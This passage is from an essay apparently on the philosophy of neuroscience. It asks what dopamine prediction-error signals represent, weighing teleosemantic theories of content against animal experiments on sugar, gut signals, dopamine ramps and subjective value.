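As with the bacteria that could also sense light, one could reply that the state represents "snake-like sight or snake-like sound". Dretske answers that some animals can learn new signs. Once the kangaroo rat has learned the snake's smell, that list is no longer correct, whereas "snake" is correct both before and after. Garson argues that the list was never the content, because the mechanism's function is to respond to whatever signs the animal comes to use through learning, rather than to a fixed set of sights and sounds.

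Dretske's account suits the reward input r better than it suits δ. Dopamine resembles his kangaroo rat case in that a tone, a light or a smell can each come to set off a burst. But the rat's state can occur when the rat hears the snake and again when it sees the snake, whereas in a trained monkey the tone sets off a burst and the expected juice does not. If the burst meant "juice", it would be absent just when the juice arrived. Even for r, the account works only if separate routes from food, such as the tongue and the gut, lead to the same state.

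Schulte requires something more specific, a constancy mechanism, which produces the same perceptual state despite large changes in the sensory input. An approaching tennis ball seems to stay about the same size as its retinal image grows. No particular image is the state's normal cause, so the state represents the ball's size. Schulte adds that the content must be the most natural, or least disjunctive, of the normal causes, which rules out a long list of retinal images. If several natural causes remain, the content is the most immediate one. The toad's state then represents a red speck, not potassium. Likewise, a taste state in the rat would represent sweetness, not energy, and the burst at saccharin would be correct.

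Garson has three objections:

- Constancy is only one way of leading many inputs to one state. Schulte's argument for it supports Dretske's more general requirement equally well, so the restriction has nothing behind it.
- The demand for a natural content gives the right answer, but only because Schulte stipulates it. Dretske gets the same answer from a fact about some animals, that they can learn new signs.
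- A red speck and a potassium-rich snack are the same insect under two descriptions. The choice between them is vertical, so it was never part of the distality problem.

Garson also considers a possible reply to the first objection, which is that Schulte meant to explain only sensory perception, where the input comes through a single sense. This reply may save Schulte's theory for vision, but it would exclude dopamine from the theory if the reward input combines signals from the mouth, the gut and the blood.

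### What makes the response worth having

Consumer-based theories begin with how the signal is used. Dopamine helps a rat learn to go back to a bush where it found sweet berries. Millikan and Papineau would ask what had to be true for this learning to benefit the rat's ancestors. A taste signal without food would not have helped them, so the dopamine signal doesn't represent the taste signal. Artiga agrees that the consumer-based approach solves the horizontal problem in this way. The approach also clearly implies that the burst that teaches a rat to go back to a saccharin bottle is a mistake, because going back does nothing for the rat's energy supply.

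The vertical problem remains, because the berries had to contain usable sugar and no poison in order to help. Millikan can exclude background conditions such as gravity, because she counts only what the least detailed explanation of the consumer's success has to mention. But Artiga points out that being nutritious and being free of poison were specific causes of that success. Martínez discusses where this leads as the output problem in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*. With enough conditions added, the signal represents whatever is good for the animal. The content then extends to survival, and a burst in response to good sugar is false if the meal ends in harm for any reason.

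Martínez also proves that we cannot use fitness to choose between properties that usually occur together. His example is a creature that eats orange, round things, most of which are peaches. The same reasoning applies to sugar. Suppose the rat's ancestors ate 100 sweet things, of which 90 contained sugar. Each sugary thing added 1 unit of fitness, and each of the other 10 subtracted 0.2 units.

| Description of the detector | Hits | False alarms | Total fitness |
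|---|---|---|---|
| Detects sugar | 90, worth 1 each | 10, costing 0.2 each | 88 |
| Detects sweetness | 100, worth 0.88 on average | 0 | 88 |

Changing the description of what the detector detects turns false alarms into hits that bring little benefit, but the meals and their effects stay the same. The detector's benefits therefore can't show that it was for detecting sugar.

A theorist could say that the burst represents all these properties together. Artiga objects that a theory should deliver contents similar to those that scientists and ordinary people use, and nobody says that a rat represents a sweet, sugary, usable, unpoisoned thing. Martínez proposes a single content built from the candidates. He looks for a cluster of properties that occur together because of some process in the world, as a peach's growth makes it round, orange and nutritious. The creature's state then represents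 peaches. Sugary food has such a cluster of properties, but saccharin has only one of them, so on this view too the burst is a mistake. Artiga thinks this approach makes progress on the vertical problem but finds serious drawbacks in the framework, and tries to combine its best features with those of Millikan's.

Martínez's proposal is hard to apply to dopamine as a whole, because juice, apple and water can all drive dopamine neurons, but no process makes them a single kind of thing. The proposal would work better if separate groups of neurons dealt with separate needs.

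### Sugar without sweetness

In *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008) studied mice that could not taste sweetness because they lacked the trpm5 gene. At first, the mice showed no preference between sugar water and plain water. They were then given one or the other in turn over six days, and came to drink much more of the sugar water (Scientific American, *Why Calories Taste Delicious*). In a final test with plain water in both bottles, they drank almost entirely from the side where the sugar had been (Scitizen, *Food Reward in the Absence of Taste Receptor Signaling*, 2008). They developed no such preference for sucralose, a sweetener with no calories.

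The experimenters also measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the ventral striatum where the RPE pattern is clearest. In normal mice, dopamine rose with both sugar and sucralose, and sugar did not raise it more than sucralose did. In the sweet-blind mice, it rose only with sugar. So either sweet taste without calories or calories without sweet taste can raise dopamine in this region. Dretske's account requires this arrangement, in which sugar affects one place in the brain by two routes.

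The normal mice's response to sucralose is harder to fit with the idea that the signal measures energy. A consumer-based theorist can call that response an error, but the mice's dopamine was as high for sucralose as for sugar. The mice were also short of food and water, and well-fed mice might respond differently. People may also differ from mice. *Intravascular Food Reward* describes an imaging study in which sugar activated dopamine areas of the midbrain but sucralose of matched taste intensity did not.

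In *Separate Circuitries Encode the Hedonic and Nutritional Values of Sugar* (2016), Tellez, Han and colleagues controlled taste and nutrition independently. Each time mice licked a spout, the licks could trigger small infusions into the stomach. The infusion contained sucralose, ordinary glucose (D-glucose) or its mirror image, L-glucose, which the body cannot use for energy. In one condition, the experimenters made the sweet drink bitter.

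| Drink | Infusion into the stomach | Dopamine in ventral striatum | Dopamine in dorsal striatum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet | sucralose | rises | no rise |
| Sweet | glucose | rises | rises |
| Sweet and bitter | glucose | no rise | rises |
| Sweet | L-glucose | rises | no rise |

The team then destroyed the cells that dopamine excites in either the dorsal or the ventral region. All the mice at first preferred the sweet drink to the bittersweet one. After the bittersweet drink was paired with glucose, intact mice and mice with ventral damage switched to it, but mice with dorsal damage did not. Activating the same dorsal cells with light made mice lick a bitter drink as readily as if it were not bitter.

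If tongue and gut produce different dopamine signals, they don't lead to a single state with sugar as its common source, and Dretske's account loses much of its support. Assigning the two signals different contents would fit better. Ventral dopamine could represent a pleasant taste, in which case its response to saccharin is correct. Dorsal dopamine could represent usable sugar, and saccharin would not cause an error because it does not trigger that signal. The separation is incomplete, however, because calories did raise ventral dopamine in the sweet-blind mice. Tellez and colleagues accept this and add that a bad taste can block the effect. Both experiments also measured dopamine in fluid collected over minutes, so they cannot show whether it came in the brief bursts that follow δ.

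"Calories" may be too broad a description of what the gut responds to. In *Flavor preference conditioning by different sugars in sweet ageusic Trpm5 knockout mice*, mice that could not taste sweetness learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose or galactose, choosing them more than 80% of the time. They did not learn to prefer a flavour paired with fructose, although fructose also supplies energy. A theory like Neander's predicts such gaps because it ties content to what the mechanism can respond to. On a consumer-based theory, the signal represents energy, and the mice failed to detect some of it.

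Part of the gut's influence travels through the vagus nerve. Han and colleagues (2018) used light to activate vagal sensory neurons from the upper gut. *Gut-to-brain interoceptive pathways in emotion-related behaviors* reports that mice worked for more stimulation of the neurons on the right side, and that dopamine signalling in the dorsal striatum increased. Stimulation on the left had neither effect. *Neuroimaging and modulation in obesity and diabetes research* describes the route de Araujo traced from fat-sensing cells in the intestine through the right vagus to the brainstem, then to the substantia nigra and dorsal striatum.

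The light activates the gut's pathway without supplying nutrients, much as saccharin activates the tongue's without supplying sugar. If dorsal dopamine represents nutrients, the light produced a false signal, but if it represents only activity in the nerve, the signal was accurate. *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* describes a similar case deeper in the brain. Stimulating these neurons while mice drank sucralose raised dopamine and reversed their usual preference for sugar over sucralose. Calling the signal false helps to explain why the mice chose the drink that could not feed them. The nerve-activity reading has no comparable explanation, since it doesn't count the signal as an error.

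Some evidence does point to several routes of the kind Dretske describes, but they are within the gut. Separate vagal neurons detect sugars and fats, and according to *Neural mechanisms linking Western diet consumption and cognitive impairment* their effects on reinforcement may add together. Sugar and fat have energy in common, and a meal with both has more of it than a meal with either alone.

A newer experiment makes the vagus nerve's role harder to interpret. In *The gut-brain vagal axis governs mesolimbic dopamine dynamics and reward events*, Onimus, Arrivet and colleagues (2026) cut the nerve below the diaphragm in mice. The operated mice worked as hard as others when each reward required one lever press, but less hard when it required five. Dopamine in their nucleus accumbens still rose when they ate, but without the increase that other mice showed just before eating. The operation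 also weakened the effects of cocaine and abolished the preference mice normally form for a place with a running wheel, though neither cocaine nor a wheel puts nutrients in the gut. The nerve may therefore set the dopamine system's general responsiveness as well as signalling a meal, so a loss of dopamine after the cut is weak evidence that the lost signal was about food.

### Mouth, gut and blood

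Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, recorded individual neurons in the ventral tegmental area of mice that had gone without water overnight. The mice drank for five minutes. While they licked, 22% of the neurons became active. A second wave of activity, involving 39% of the neurons, began about ten minutes after the mice started drinking, when the bottle was already gone.

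Salt water served the same purpose as saccharin, because thirsty mice that have never encountered it will drink it even though it dehydrates them. It produced the early response to licking but not the late one. Water infused into the stomach produced the late response without any drinking. Further injections showed that the late response followed the concentration of the blood far more than its volume or pressure. For thirst, then, the early response resembles a taste signal, and the late one follows a change in the body that drinking normally causes.

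Food divided the neurons in a similar way. A liquid meal infused into the stomach activated 10% of them during the infusion and 13% afterwards, when most of the nutrients were passing into the blood. A neuron's response at one stage did not predict its response at another, and its response to water did not predict its response to food. These varied responses suit Martínez's proposal better than a single dopamine signal would, because each group of neurons could represent a different kind of thing.

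The location of the nutrient signal is less certain. Grove and colleagues measured dopamine release at seven sites and found that nutrients in the gut raised it only in the amygdala, a region involved in learning about good and bad outcomes. Tellez and colleagues found a rise in the dorsal striatum, and Onimus and colleagues found one in the nucleus accumbens, both among the seven sites. The three teams infused different foods, and Tellez and colleagues measured dopamine in collected fluid, while the other two teams used a fluorescent sensor. All three teams found that food in the gut affects dopamine without being tasted, but they differ on where it does so.

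These neurons respond similarly to water delivered by different routes, but this may not be anything like perceptual constancy. Most neurons that responded after drinking also responded after an infusion into the stomach, and responses to infusions matched responses to injections of water into the abdomen. In size constancy, the sensory input changes while the object stays the same. Drinking, infusion and injection all dilute the blood, however, so the input to the brain's own sensors of dehydration may be much the same each time. If so, the neurons reliably detect one bodily condition, which is not enough to support Schulte's argument.

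The evidence also counts against constancy for nutrients. Constancy would require a neuron to respond alike to sugar on the tongue, in the gut and in the blood, and neurons' responses at different stages did not correlate. Their responses after a liquid meal did correlate with their responses to glucose that the experimenters injected or infused, but these are all late responses.

### The effect of need

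Water also produced a smaller late response in mice that were not short of it. Papageorgiou and colleagues (2016) found a related effect with food. They let rats eat their fill of either food pellets or sugar solution, then offered them a choice between the two. Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens fell for the reward the rats had just filled up on. In late 2025, *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* reported that both real and artificial hunger also control dopamine neurons' responses to cues.

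A full rat's weak response to sugar is accurate if r represents progress towards restoring the body's balance, because a full rat has little left to restore. If r represents sugar, the response is an underestimate, because the amount of sugar is the same however full the rat is. These results therefore favour a content beyond sugar itself, such as its effect on the body. They don't rule sugar out, because need could strengthen or weaken a signal without changing what it represents.

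Grove and colleagues found that activating thirst neurons in mice that had drunk enough barely changed dopamine activity on its own, but made the dopamine response to infused water much larger. That large response was false on the restored-balance reading, since the mice needed no water, but on the water reading it was wrong only about the amount of water. A consumer-based theory gives a reason to prefer the restored-balance reading, because learning to seek water helped thirsty ancestors more than ones that had just drunk.

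### What the animal's own corrections move towards

On the theories so far, a signal's content depends on its history. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that this leaves Dretske with a dilemma. If a state must correlate perfectly with something during learning to represent it, contents are definite, but real learning almost never involves perfect correlations. If a weaker correlation is enough, then a state in a bird's brain that correlates with houseflies also correlates with flies, prey and small dark specks, and nothing determines which of these it represents.

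Buckner proposes instead that a state represents whatever it tends to track more accurately as the animal learns from its prediction errors. On this view, the animal can discover and correct its own mistakes. Buckner's proposal is about flexible learning by whole animals, so applying it to a single reward input extends it beyond its intended scope. But it gives a testable answer for saccharin. If the response to sweetness represents nutrition, it should fade as the animal discovers that saccharin provides none.

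*Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food* reports that saccharin evoked much less dopamine release after earlier exposure to it, while earlier exposure to sugar had no such effect. On Buckner's view, the first burst at saccharin was a mistake that the animal's later experience corrected. On Neander's view, the signal represents surface features, so the first burst was correct and its content gives no reason why the response should have changed.

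Grove and colleagues tested whether late dopamine signals help make corrections of this kind. They gave mice fluids whose taste and rehydrating effect they could vary separately, with a delay between the two. The mice quickly learned to prefer whichever fluid rehydrated them. When the experimenters silenced dopamine neurons after the mice drank, the mice did not learn this preference. The mice therefore need the late signal to learn which fluid is worth drinking.

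Buckner's proposal also explains why the signal's content should not extend to survival. A rat can learn from an empty gut or a rise in blood sugar, but not from its own death or the number of its grandchildren, so no correction could make the signal track those more closely.

The proposal's implications for the late signals themselves are less clear. Signals from the gut and blood can correct the response to taste, but nothing later corrects them. When experimenters stimulated neurons while mice drank sucralose, the mice's learning moved towards sucralose. One could conclude that learning always moves towards activity in certain neurons, and towards nutrients only when they cause that activity. Buckner can answer that content depends on the most likely stable future, and that a rat's most likely future doesn't include stimulation through optical fibres. That answer keeps nutrition as the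 content, but it relies on facts about the animal's normal surroundings, as backward-looking theories do.

The behaviour of rats and mice only partly supports the view that the signal represents nutrition. *Parallels and Overlap* notes that animals strongly prefer sugar to saccharin even when the two are equally sweet. But in an experiment in *The subthalamic nucleus keeps you high on emotion*, hungry rats given a free choice between saccharin and glucose came to prefer saccharin from the second five-day block onwards. They kept choosing it as the glucose became more concentrated, although they had weeks to learn that it did not feed them. If corrections fix the content, these rats' choices favour sweetness as the content, and the case for nutrition depends on conditions in which taste does not outweigh calories.

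## Reward, value or change in expectation: experiments that separate them

Whatever the reward input stands for, a burst could represent the reward that has just arrived, the value of the animal's present situation, or a change in what the animal expects. In most experiments, at least two of these rise together. An unexpected drop of juice is a reward and also leaves the monkey better off than it expected. An unexpected tone brings no reward, but for a trained monkey it raises both value and expectation. A burst in response to the juice or the tone therefore doesn't show which of these quantities the signal tracks.

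To separate reward, value and change in expectation, an experimenter has to hold one steady while another changes. Giving the same reward after different histories keeps the reward constant while the prediction varies. When an animal walks up to a reward it fully expects, value rises without any surprise.

### The same reward after different histories

*Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Encode a Quantitative Reward Prediction Error Signal* (Bayer and Glimcher, 2005) describes a task in which the same amount of water could be better or worse than a monkey expected. In each four-second trial, the monkey looked at a central light and chose when to move its eyes to a target. It earned water if it moved during a certain part of the trial, and the amount rose from 0.2 ml at the start of that part to 0.28 ml at the end. Nothing marked this period, and the experimenters shifted it about every 100 trials.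 A monkey might therefore get 0.24 ml after several trials with no water, or after several trials that each earned 0.28 ml.

The analysis looked for the combination of the current reward and the ten before it that best predicted a neuron's firing. The candidates imply different weights. Suppose that after each trial the monkey moves its estimate of value halfway towards the latest reward. The latest reward then makes up half of the new estimate, the one before it a quarter, and so on:

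| What the firing follows | This trial | One back | Two back | Three back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward just received | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value after the update | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Reward minus the earlier estimate | 1 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.125 |

The recordings matched the general pattern in the last row. The current reward had a large positive weight, and earlier rewards had negative weights that faded to zero after six or seven trials. Reward history significantly affected 44 of the 50 neurons analysed. A signal for reward alone would not depend on earlier trials, and a signal for value would rise with earlier rewards instead of falling.

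Because the monkeys made eye movements at different times, the prediction could have been either the average of recent rewards regardless of what the monkey had done, or the average for eye movements made at that particular time. The overall average predicted firing much better for almost every neuron. In this task, then, the neurons seem to have compared each reward with something like the value of the state, not with a separate estimate for each action.

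Reward history explained on average only 29% of the variation in a neuron's firing, and the relationship held only for outcomes that were better than expected or slightly worse. When outcomes were clearly worse than expected, firing no longer varied with the size of the error, probably because these neurons fire only about five times a second at rest and soon reach zero. The result therefore supports an error signal for better-than-expected outcomes, but reveals little about how the brain registers the size of a disappointment.

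### The slow rise towards a reward

A different kind of dopamine signal seemed to support the value interpretation. In *Prolonged dopamine signalling in striatum signals proximity and value of distant rewards*, Howe, Tierney and colleagues (2013) measured dopamine while rats ran through a T-shaped maze for chocolate milk, with a tone indicating whether to turn left or right. They mainly found a gradual rise, or ramp, that began with the trial and ended after the rat reached the goal. Ramps appeared in 75% of sessions in the ventromedial striatum and 42% in the dorsolateral striatum.

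A trained rat should have no prediction errors as it approaches milk it expects. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the correct values of the last four positions before the milk are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Moving from the first position to the second gives an error of 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729 = 0, and the other steps also give zero. A signal that represents value should therefore ramp up as the rat nears the milk, while one that represents prediction error should stay flat.

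Howe and colleagues also checked whether the dopamine ramp simply measured time. If it did, longer runs should have ended at a higher level. Across 2,273 trials with ramps, the correlation between peak dopamine and trial length was 0.0004. When a rat paused during a run, dopamine stayed up or dipped slightly, as it should if it depended on how near the rat was to the milk. The ramps were larger on the way to a larger reward, and when the experimenters swapped the large and small rewards, the larger ramps followed the large reward.

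*A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales* (Kim, Malik and colleagues, 2019) cites work by Hamid, Mohebi and their colleagues, who interpreted slow changes in dopamine as the value of the animal's current state. Such a signal could help explain motivation, since an animal has more reason to keep going as a reward gets closer. Mohebi's group also found no ramp in the firing of neurons in the ventral tegmental area, and proposed that local processes in the striatum controlled dopamine release there. On that view, the firing could represent prediction errors while the release represents values.

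But a ramp could also represent prediction errors. The theorist Samuel Gershman showed that errors can ramp if the animal's value estimates rise steeply enough near the goal. If the estimates are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and γ is still 0.9, the errors between them are 0.08, 0.16 and 0.32. Dudhabhate and Costa call this a straightforward change to the standard model. It leaves open why the errors persist, since ordinary TD learning would use them to correct the estimates until the errors disappeared.

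### Jumps along a virtual track

Kim and colleagues (*Cell*, 2020) designed an experiment to distinguish value from its rate of change. Mice with their heads held still above a wheel watched a moving scene, so that they seemed to travel along a track towards a drop of water. The scene moved at a constant speed whether or not the mice ran. As the mice learned the task, activity in their dopamine fibres began to ramp up over the last three or four seconds of the approach.

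On some trials the scene jumped forward. Suppose three places on the track have values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Jumps from the first place to the third and from the second to the third both end at 0.5, but the first jump raises the value by 0.4 and the second by only 0.2. A value signal should step up to the same level after both jumps and then keep climbing to its maximum at the water. An error signal should have a brief peak that is higher for the longer jump.

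The team also paused the scene for five seconds and ran it at twice or half the usual speed. At double speed, the mouse passes through the same values in half the time, so value changes twice as much each second.

| Test | If the signal is value | If the signal is error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long jump | step up, with the maximum still to come | high, brief peak | peak 2.25 times the top of the usual ramp |
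| Short jump | step up to the same level | lower, brief peak | peak 1.35 times the top of the usual ramp |
| Pause | stays level | falls to baseline | fell to baseline |
| Double speed | usual maximum | higher maximum | higher maximum |
| Half speed | usual maximum | lower maximum | lower maximum |

The jumps give the strongest evidence that the signal does not represent value. They left the mouse well short of the water, yet the signal rose above the level it usually reached near the water. The pause is weaker evidence, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, because a mouse might conclude that the trial was over and lower its estimate of value.

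Jumps of equal length along the track produced larger responses nearer the water, which suggests that value rises more steeply there, as Gershman's explanation of the ramps requires. On ordinary trials, without jumps or changes of speed, the value and error models fitted the recordings about equally well.

The responses to the jumps were probably not just startle, because they were larger when the track led to more water, and mice that had not learned to expect a reward on the track did not respond in this way. The team also replaced the track with a bar that moved down a screen, and the mice received water when it reached a certain height. The bar produced ramps too, so ramps do not require apparent movement through space.

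Recordings from 19 neurons cast doubt on the idea that firing and dopamine release carry different signals. Firing ramped up by an average of about 1.9 spikes a second, and most neurons fired bursts at jumps, including some whose firing usually ramped down. Each spike raises the calcium signal for seconds, which makes a small ramp in firing look larger. Kim and colleagues argue that similar delays in the dopamine sensor can explain the mismatch between firing and release that Mohebi's group found over seconds, but not differences lasting minutes.

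These results conflict with those of Howe and colleagues on two points. Dopamine stayed high when the rats paused, but fell in the mice when the scene stopped. Its peak depended on how fast the scene moved for the mice, but not on how fast the rats ran. The rats chose when to pause and could start again, so pausing made the milk no less certain. That may explain the first difference, but it doesn't explain the second.

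The recording location may also matter. Other experiments in mice found ramps in dopamine neurons that supply the medial nucleus accumbens, and a signal that tracked the ramps' rate of change in neurons that supply the lateral part. Howe's ramps were most common in the ventromedial striatum, while Kim's team recorded firing in the lateral ventral tegmental area, so both groups could be right about different neurons.

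### When ramps appear

Dopamine does not ramp up during every approach to a reward. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) played mice an eight-second tone and gave them sugar water a second after it ended. The tone either stayed at one pitch or changed steadily in pitch, which indicated how close the reward was. The gap between trials averaged either 8 or 55 seconds.

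Dopamine ramped up only when the pitch changed and the gaps were short. The ramps appeared on the first day of that condition and disappeared on the first day of the next. Even within that condition, a longer gap before a trial tended to make its ramp shallower. Mice that ran down a virtual corridor also had ramps only when the gaps were short, although the ramps took longer to appear or disappear when the gaps changed.

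The gap comes before the tone, so it changes neither the sugar water nor the delay between the tone and the sugar water. Each candidate can still explain the result if the gap changes how much the mice discount delayed rewards. A value signal rises more steeply when discounting is stronger, so the value reading has to assume that short gaps make the mice discount more. Floeder and colleagues note that an existing error model of ramps has to assume the opposite, because its ramps come from weaker discounting. Neither assumption has clear independent support, and measuring discounting under both kinds of gap would be a useful test.

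The result is harder to reconcile with the idea that ramps motivate the animal. Towards the end of the tone, the mice licked in anticipation at similar rates whether or not their dopamine ramped, and in the corridor they ran equally fast just before the reward. Floeder and colleagues prefer a theory in which dopamine helps an animal look back from a reward to find its causes, and in which the animal looks back over a shorter period when events are frequent. However, they say they did not design the experiments to choose between theories.

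In June 2026 Priestley and Akam (2026), in *Dopamine ramps as a normative consequence of dual-process control*, offered an explanation of why an error might keep ramping in an animal that knows its way. They propose that the brain estimates value in two ways. One system slowly learns and stores a value for each state. The other works values out from a map of the surroundings, and needs only a few visits to a goal to do so. The error then compares the stored value of the present state with a mixture of the two estimates for the next state:

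δ = r + γ[kV_map(s′) + (1 − k)V_stored(s′)] − V_stored(s)

The weight given to the map is k. Suppose k is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and all the stored values are still 0, while the map gives the next three states values of 0.729, 0.81 and 0.9. The errors ramp up from 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.729 = 0.33 to 0.36 and then 0.41. The rat's behaviour looks expert because it can already find its way by the map. As the stored values catch up with the map's, the errors shrink to zero.

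This fits experiments by Guru and colleagues in which ramps faded over long training and came back when the rewards changed places. *Dynamic mesolimbic dopamine signaling during action sequence learning and expectation violation*, a 2016 rat study, similarly found that the rise in dopamine during a practised sequence of actions disappeared after extended training. It returned when the reward was unexpectedly larger, but not when only the reward's identity, such as its taste, changed. But the ramps in Floeder's tone experiment stayed stable over eight days. Priestley and Akam tested their proposal only in simulations, which also reproduced the responses to jumps and changes of speed.

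If their model is right, it distinguishes two possible contents of the error signal that the standard formula does not. A rat with a good map expects the milk throughout the run, so its best estimate of its prospects doesn't improve along the way. An error of 0.36 is then false if it represents an improvement in that best estimate, but correct if it represents how far the stored value fell short of the mixed estimate.

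### A test for every version of the error theory

The experiments so far rely on assumptions about how values change or how the animal learns. Caplin and Dean's lottery test avoids many of these assumptions. It checks whether a signal could be a prediction error under some assignment of rewards to prizes and predictions to lotteries. Prizes must fall in the same order of signal strength whichever lottery they come from, lotteries must fall in the same order whichever prize is won, and the signal must be the same for every prize that was certain.

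We can compare three possible signals using a hypothetical ticket that pays £10 or nothing, with either a 25% or a 75% chance of winning. We define surprise as 1 minus the probability of the outcome that occurred.

| Signal | Win at 25% | Nothing at 25% | Win at 75% | Nothing at 75% | Certain win | Certain nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward received | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Surprise | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
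| Prediction error | 7.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 | −7.5 | 0 | 0 |

Only the error signal passes. The reward signal fails because a guaranteed £10 produces a larger response than a guaranteed £0, and a signal for the ticket's value once the result is known would fail for the same reason. The surprise signal fails because winning produces a larger response than losing with one ticket and a smaller response with the other.

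In *Testing the Reward Prediction Error Hypothesis with an Axiomatic Model* (2010), Rutledge, Dean, Caplin and Glimcher applied the test to brain scans of people gambling for small sums. Activity in the striatum, medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and posterior cingulate cortex met the conditions. Activity in the anterior insula did not, so no prediction-error model could explain it, whatever rewards and predictions the model assumed. The researchers suggested that the insula's activity might reflect how striking an outcome was.

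A failure is therefore more informative than a poor fit to one model. With two prizes, a pass shows that some measures of reward and prediction fit the signal, but not that the brain subtracts one from the other. A brain that divided the reward by the prediction would also pass, as long as both were positive. The test also doesn't identify what makes one prize more rewarding than another. The scans measured changes in blood oxygen, not dopamine, so the signal in areas that passed could reflect activity from other sources.

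### Amount or worth to the animal

An error of 0.15 ml of juice may matter more to a monkey at some times than at others. Economists use choices to infer utility, a measure of how much a quantity is worth to someone. Marginal utility is the utility added by a small increase in that quantity. If dopamine responses track the amount of juice, equal errors in millilitres should produce equal responses, but if they track utility, the same error should produce a larger response where marginal utility is higher.

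In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014) first measured utility in two monkeys by offering them a choice between a gamble and a safe amount of juice. They set the utility of 0.1 ml at 0 and that of 1.2 ml at 1. On one day, a monkey was equally willing to take 0.76 ml for certain or an even chance of 0.1 or 1.2 ml, so 0.76 ml had a utility of 0.5. The experimenters then used 0.76 ml as an outcome in new gambles to find the amounts with utilities of 0.25 and 0.75, and repeated this process until they had a utility curve.

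The curve was steepest in the middle. The team then recorded dopamine neurons while the monkeys received gambles without having to choose. In each of three gambles, the larger outcome exceeded the average by exactly 0.15 ml:

| Even chance of | Average | Error at the larger outcome | Marginal utility | Size of dopamine response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.4 ml | 0.25 ml | +0.15 ml | lower | 0.7 |
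| 0.5 or 0.8 ml | 0.65 ml | +0.15 ml | higher | 1.4 |
| 0.9 or 1.2 ml | 1.05 ml | +0.15 ml | lower | 0.6 |

The last column compares the response with the neurons' usual activity, in standardised units. The middle response was about twice as large as each of the others, although the errors in juice were equal. Across the whole set of neurons, responses to the smaller outcomes were not significantly related to utility, perhaps for the same reason that Bayer and Glimcher found flat responses to clearly negative errors.

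Cues gave a similar result. An even chance of 0.1 or 1.2 ml has the same average as an even chance of 0.5 or 0.8 ml, but the monkeys valued the riskier gamble more, and its cue produced a larger dopamine response. In another 2014 study, *Dopamine prediction error responses integrate subjective value from different reward dimensions*, Lak, Stauffer and Schultz compared different kinds of food and drink, for which millilitres could not provide a common measure. Dopamine responses followed each monkey's preferences among them.

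Preferences also shift from moment to moment. In *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, Hill, Hickman and colleagues (2024) trained monkeys to bid for juice under rules that made it best to bid what the juice was worth to them. A monkey's bids for the same amount varied from trial to trial, and its dopamine responses varied with the bids.

Together, these experiments are strong evidence that the signal does not represent the physical amount of reward. They also help with the missing unit, since choices between gambles fix the relative distances between rewards on the scale, though not the size of one unit.

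It is less clear that the signal represents worth beyond the animal's own preferences. The experimenters measured worth by the animals' choices, which dopamine helps to train. When Stauffer and colleagues fed the recorded responses into a TD model, the model came to assign a higher value to the riskier gamble, which the monkeys also preferred. They add that their data can't show whether dopamine is the original source of the monkeys' utilities. If it were, the signal would match those utilities because it had produced them, and a systematic mismatch would be hard to imagine. Preference and benefit to the body can differ, as when a hungry rat prefers saccharin to glucose, but none of these juice experiments separated the two.

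### Descriptions that never come apart

When a signal stops following a candidate content, that counts against the candidate but doesn't refute it, because representations can be false. A vervet's eagle call can mean "eagle" even if most calls are false alarms. Someone who thinks dopamine represents value could say that the signal misrepresents value when a mouse jumps forward along a virtual track, since none of its ancestors ever moved in this way.

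This defence is harder to apply to Bayer and Glimcher's monkeys, because getting the same amount of water after good and bad runs is ordinary. If the signal represented value, it would be wrong on trial after trial, by just the amount that would make it a prediction error. Given a theory of content that determines which conditions are normal for the signal, such results can rule out value, or reward alone, as its content.

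Such experiments can't separate other pairs of candidates. If the outcome was 0.4 better than the stored prediction, then the prediction was 0.4 lower than the outcome, so no change to the juice, the odds or the maze could make one description true and the other false. More recordings of the errors would fit both descriptions equally well, as they would the different ways of dividing an error between reward and value.

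Yet such descriptions can differ in what they imply should be corrected. Suppose someone pours 1.4 litres of water into a jug that holds 1 litre. "There is 0.4 litres too much water" and "the jug is 0.4 litres too small" are true in exactly the same cases. But someone acting on the first would pour less water next time, while someone acting on the second would fetch a larger jug.

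## Whether dopamine signals are about reward at all

Reward, value and change in expectation all concern how well things are going for the animal, and a standard TD learner tracks only that. If a rat expects a grape drink worth 1 and gets a fruit punch worth 1, δ = 1 − 1 = 0 and the learner changes nothing. Yet dopamine neurons in rats respond to such swaps. Dopamine also responds to neutral sounds that no reward follows, and in one part of the striatum it varies with the animal's own movements. A burst might therefore represent what happened and not only how good it was.

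### A new flavour of equal value

Takahashi, Batchelor and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine Neurons Respond to Errors in the Prediction of Sensory Features*, concluded that dopamine neurons do more than signal errors about value. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, analysed a variant of the same task in more detail. An odour told a rat whether to go to the left or the right well, where it found one or three drops of grape or tropical punch Kool-Aid. During each session the experimenters cut three drops to one, restored them, swapped the flavour of all three, and then swapped the flavour of the second drop only. The rats responded equally fast for both flavours and showed no preference between them in a separate drinking test, so swapping the flavour seems not to have changed the reward's value to them.

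The team identified 30 neurons as probably dopaminergic. These neurons fired less when drops were missing and more when extra drops arrived, as a reward prediction error signal should. But they also fired more when the flavour changed, and the increase was about the same whether grape replaced punch or punch replaced grape. The neurons were not simply registering surprise, because missing drops are surprising too and lowered their firing. A burst from one neuron could mean "better than predicted" or "not the flavour predicted", so the disjunction problem arises here too.

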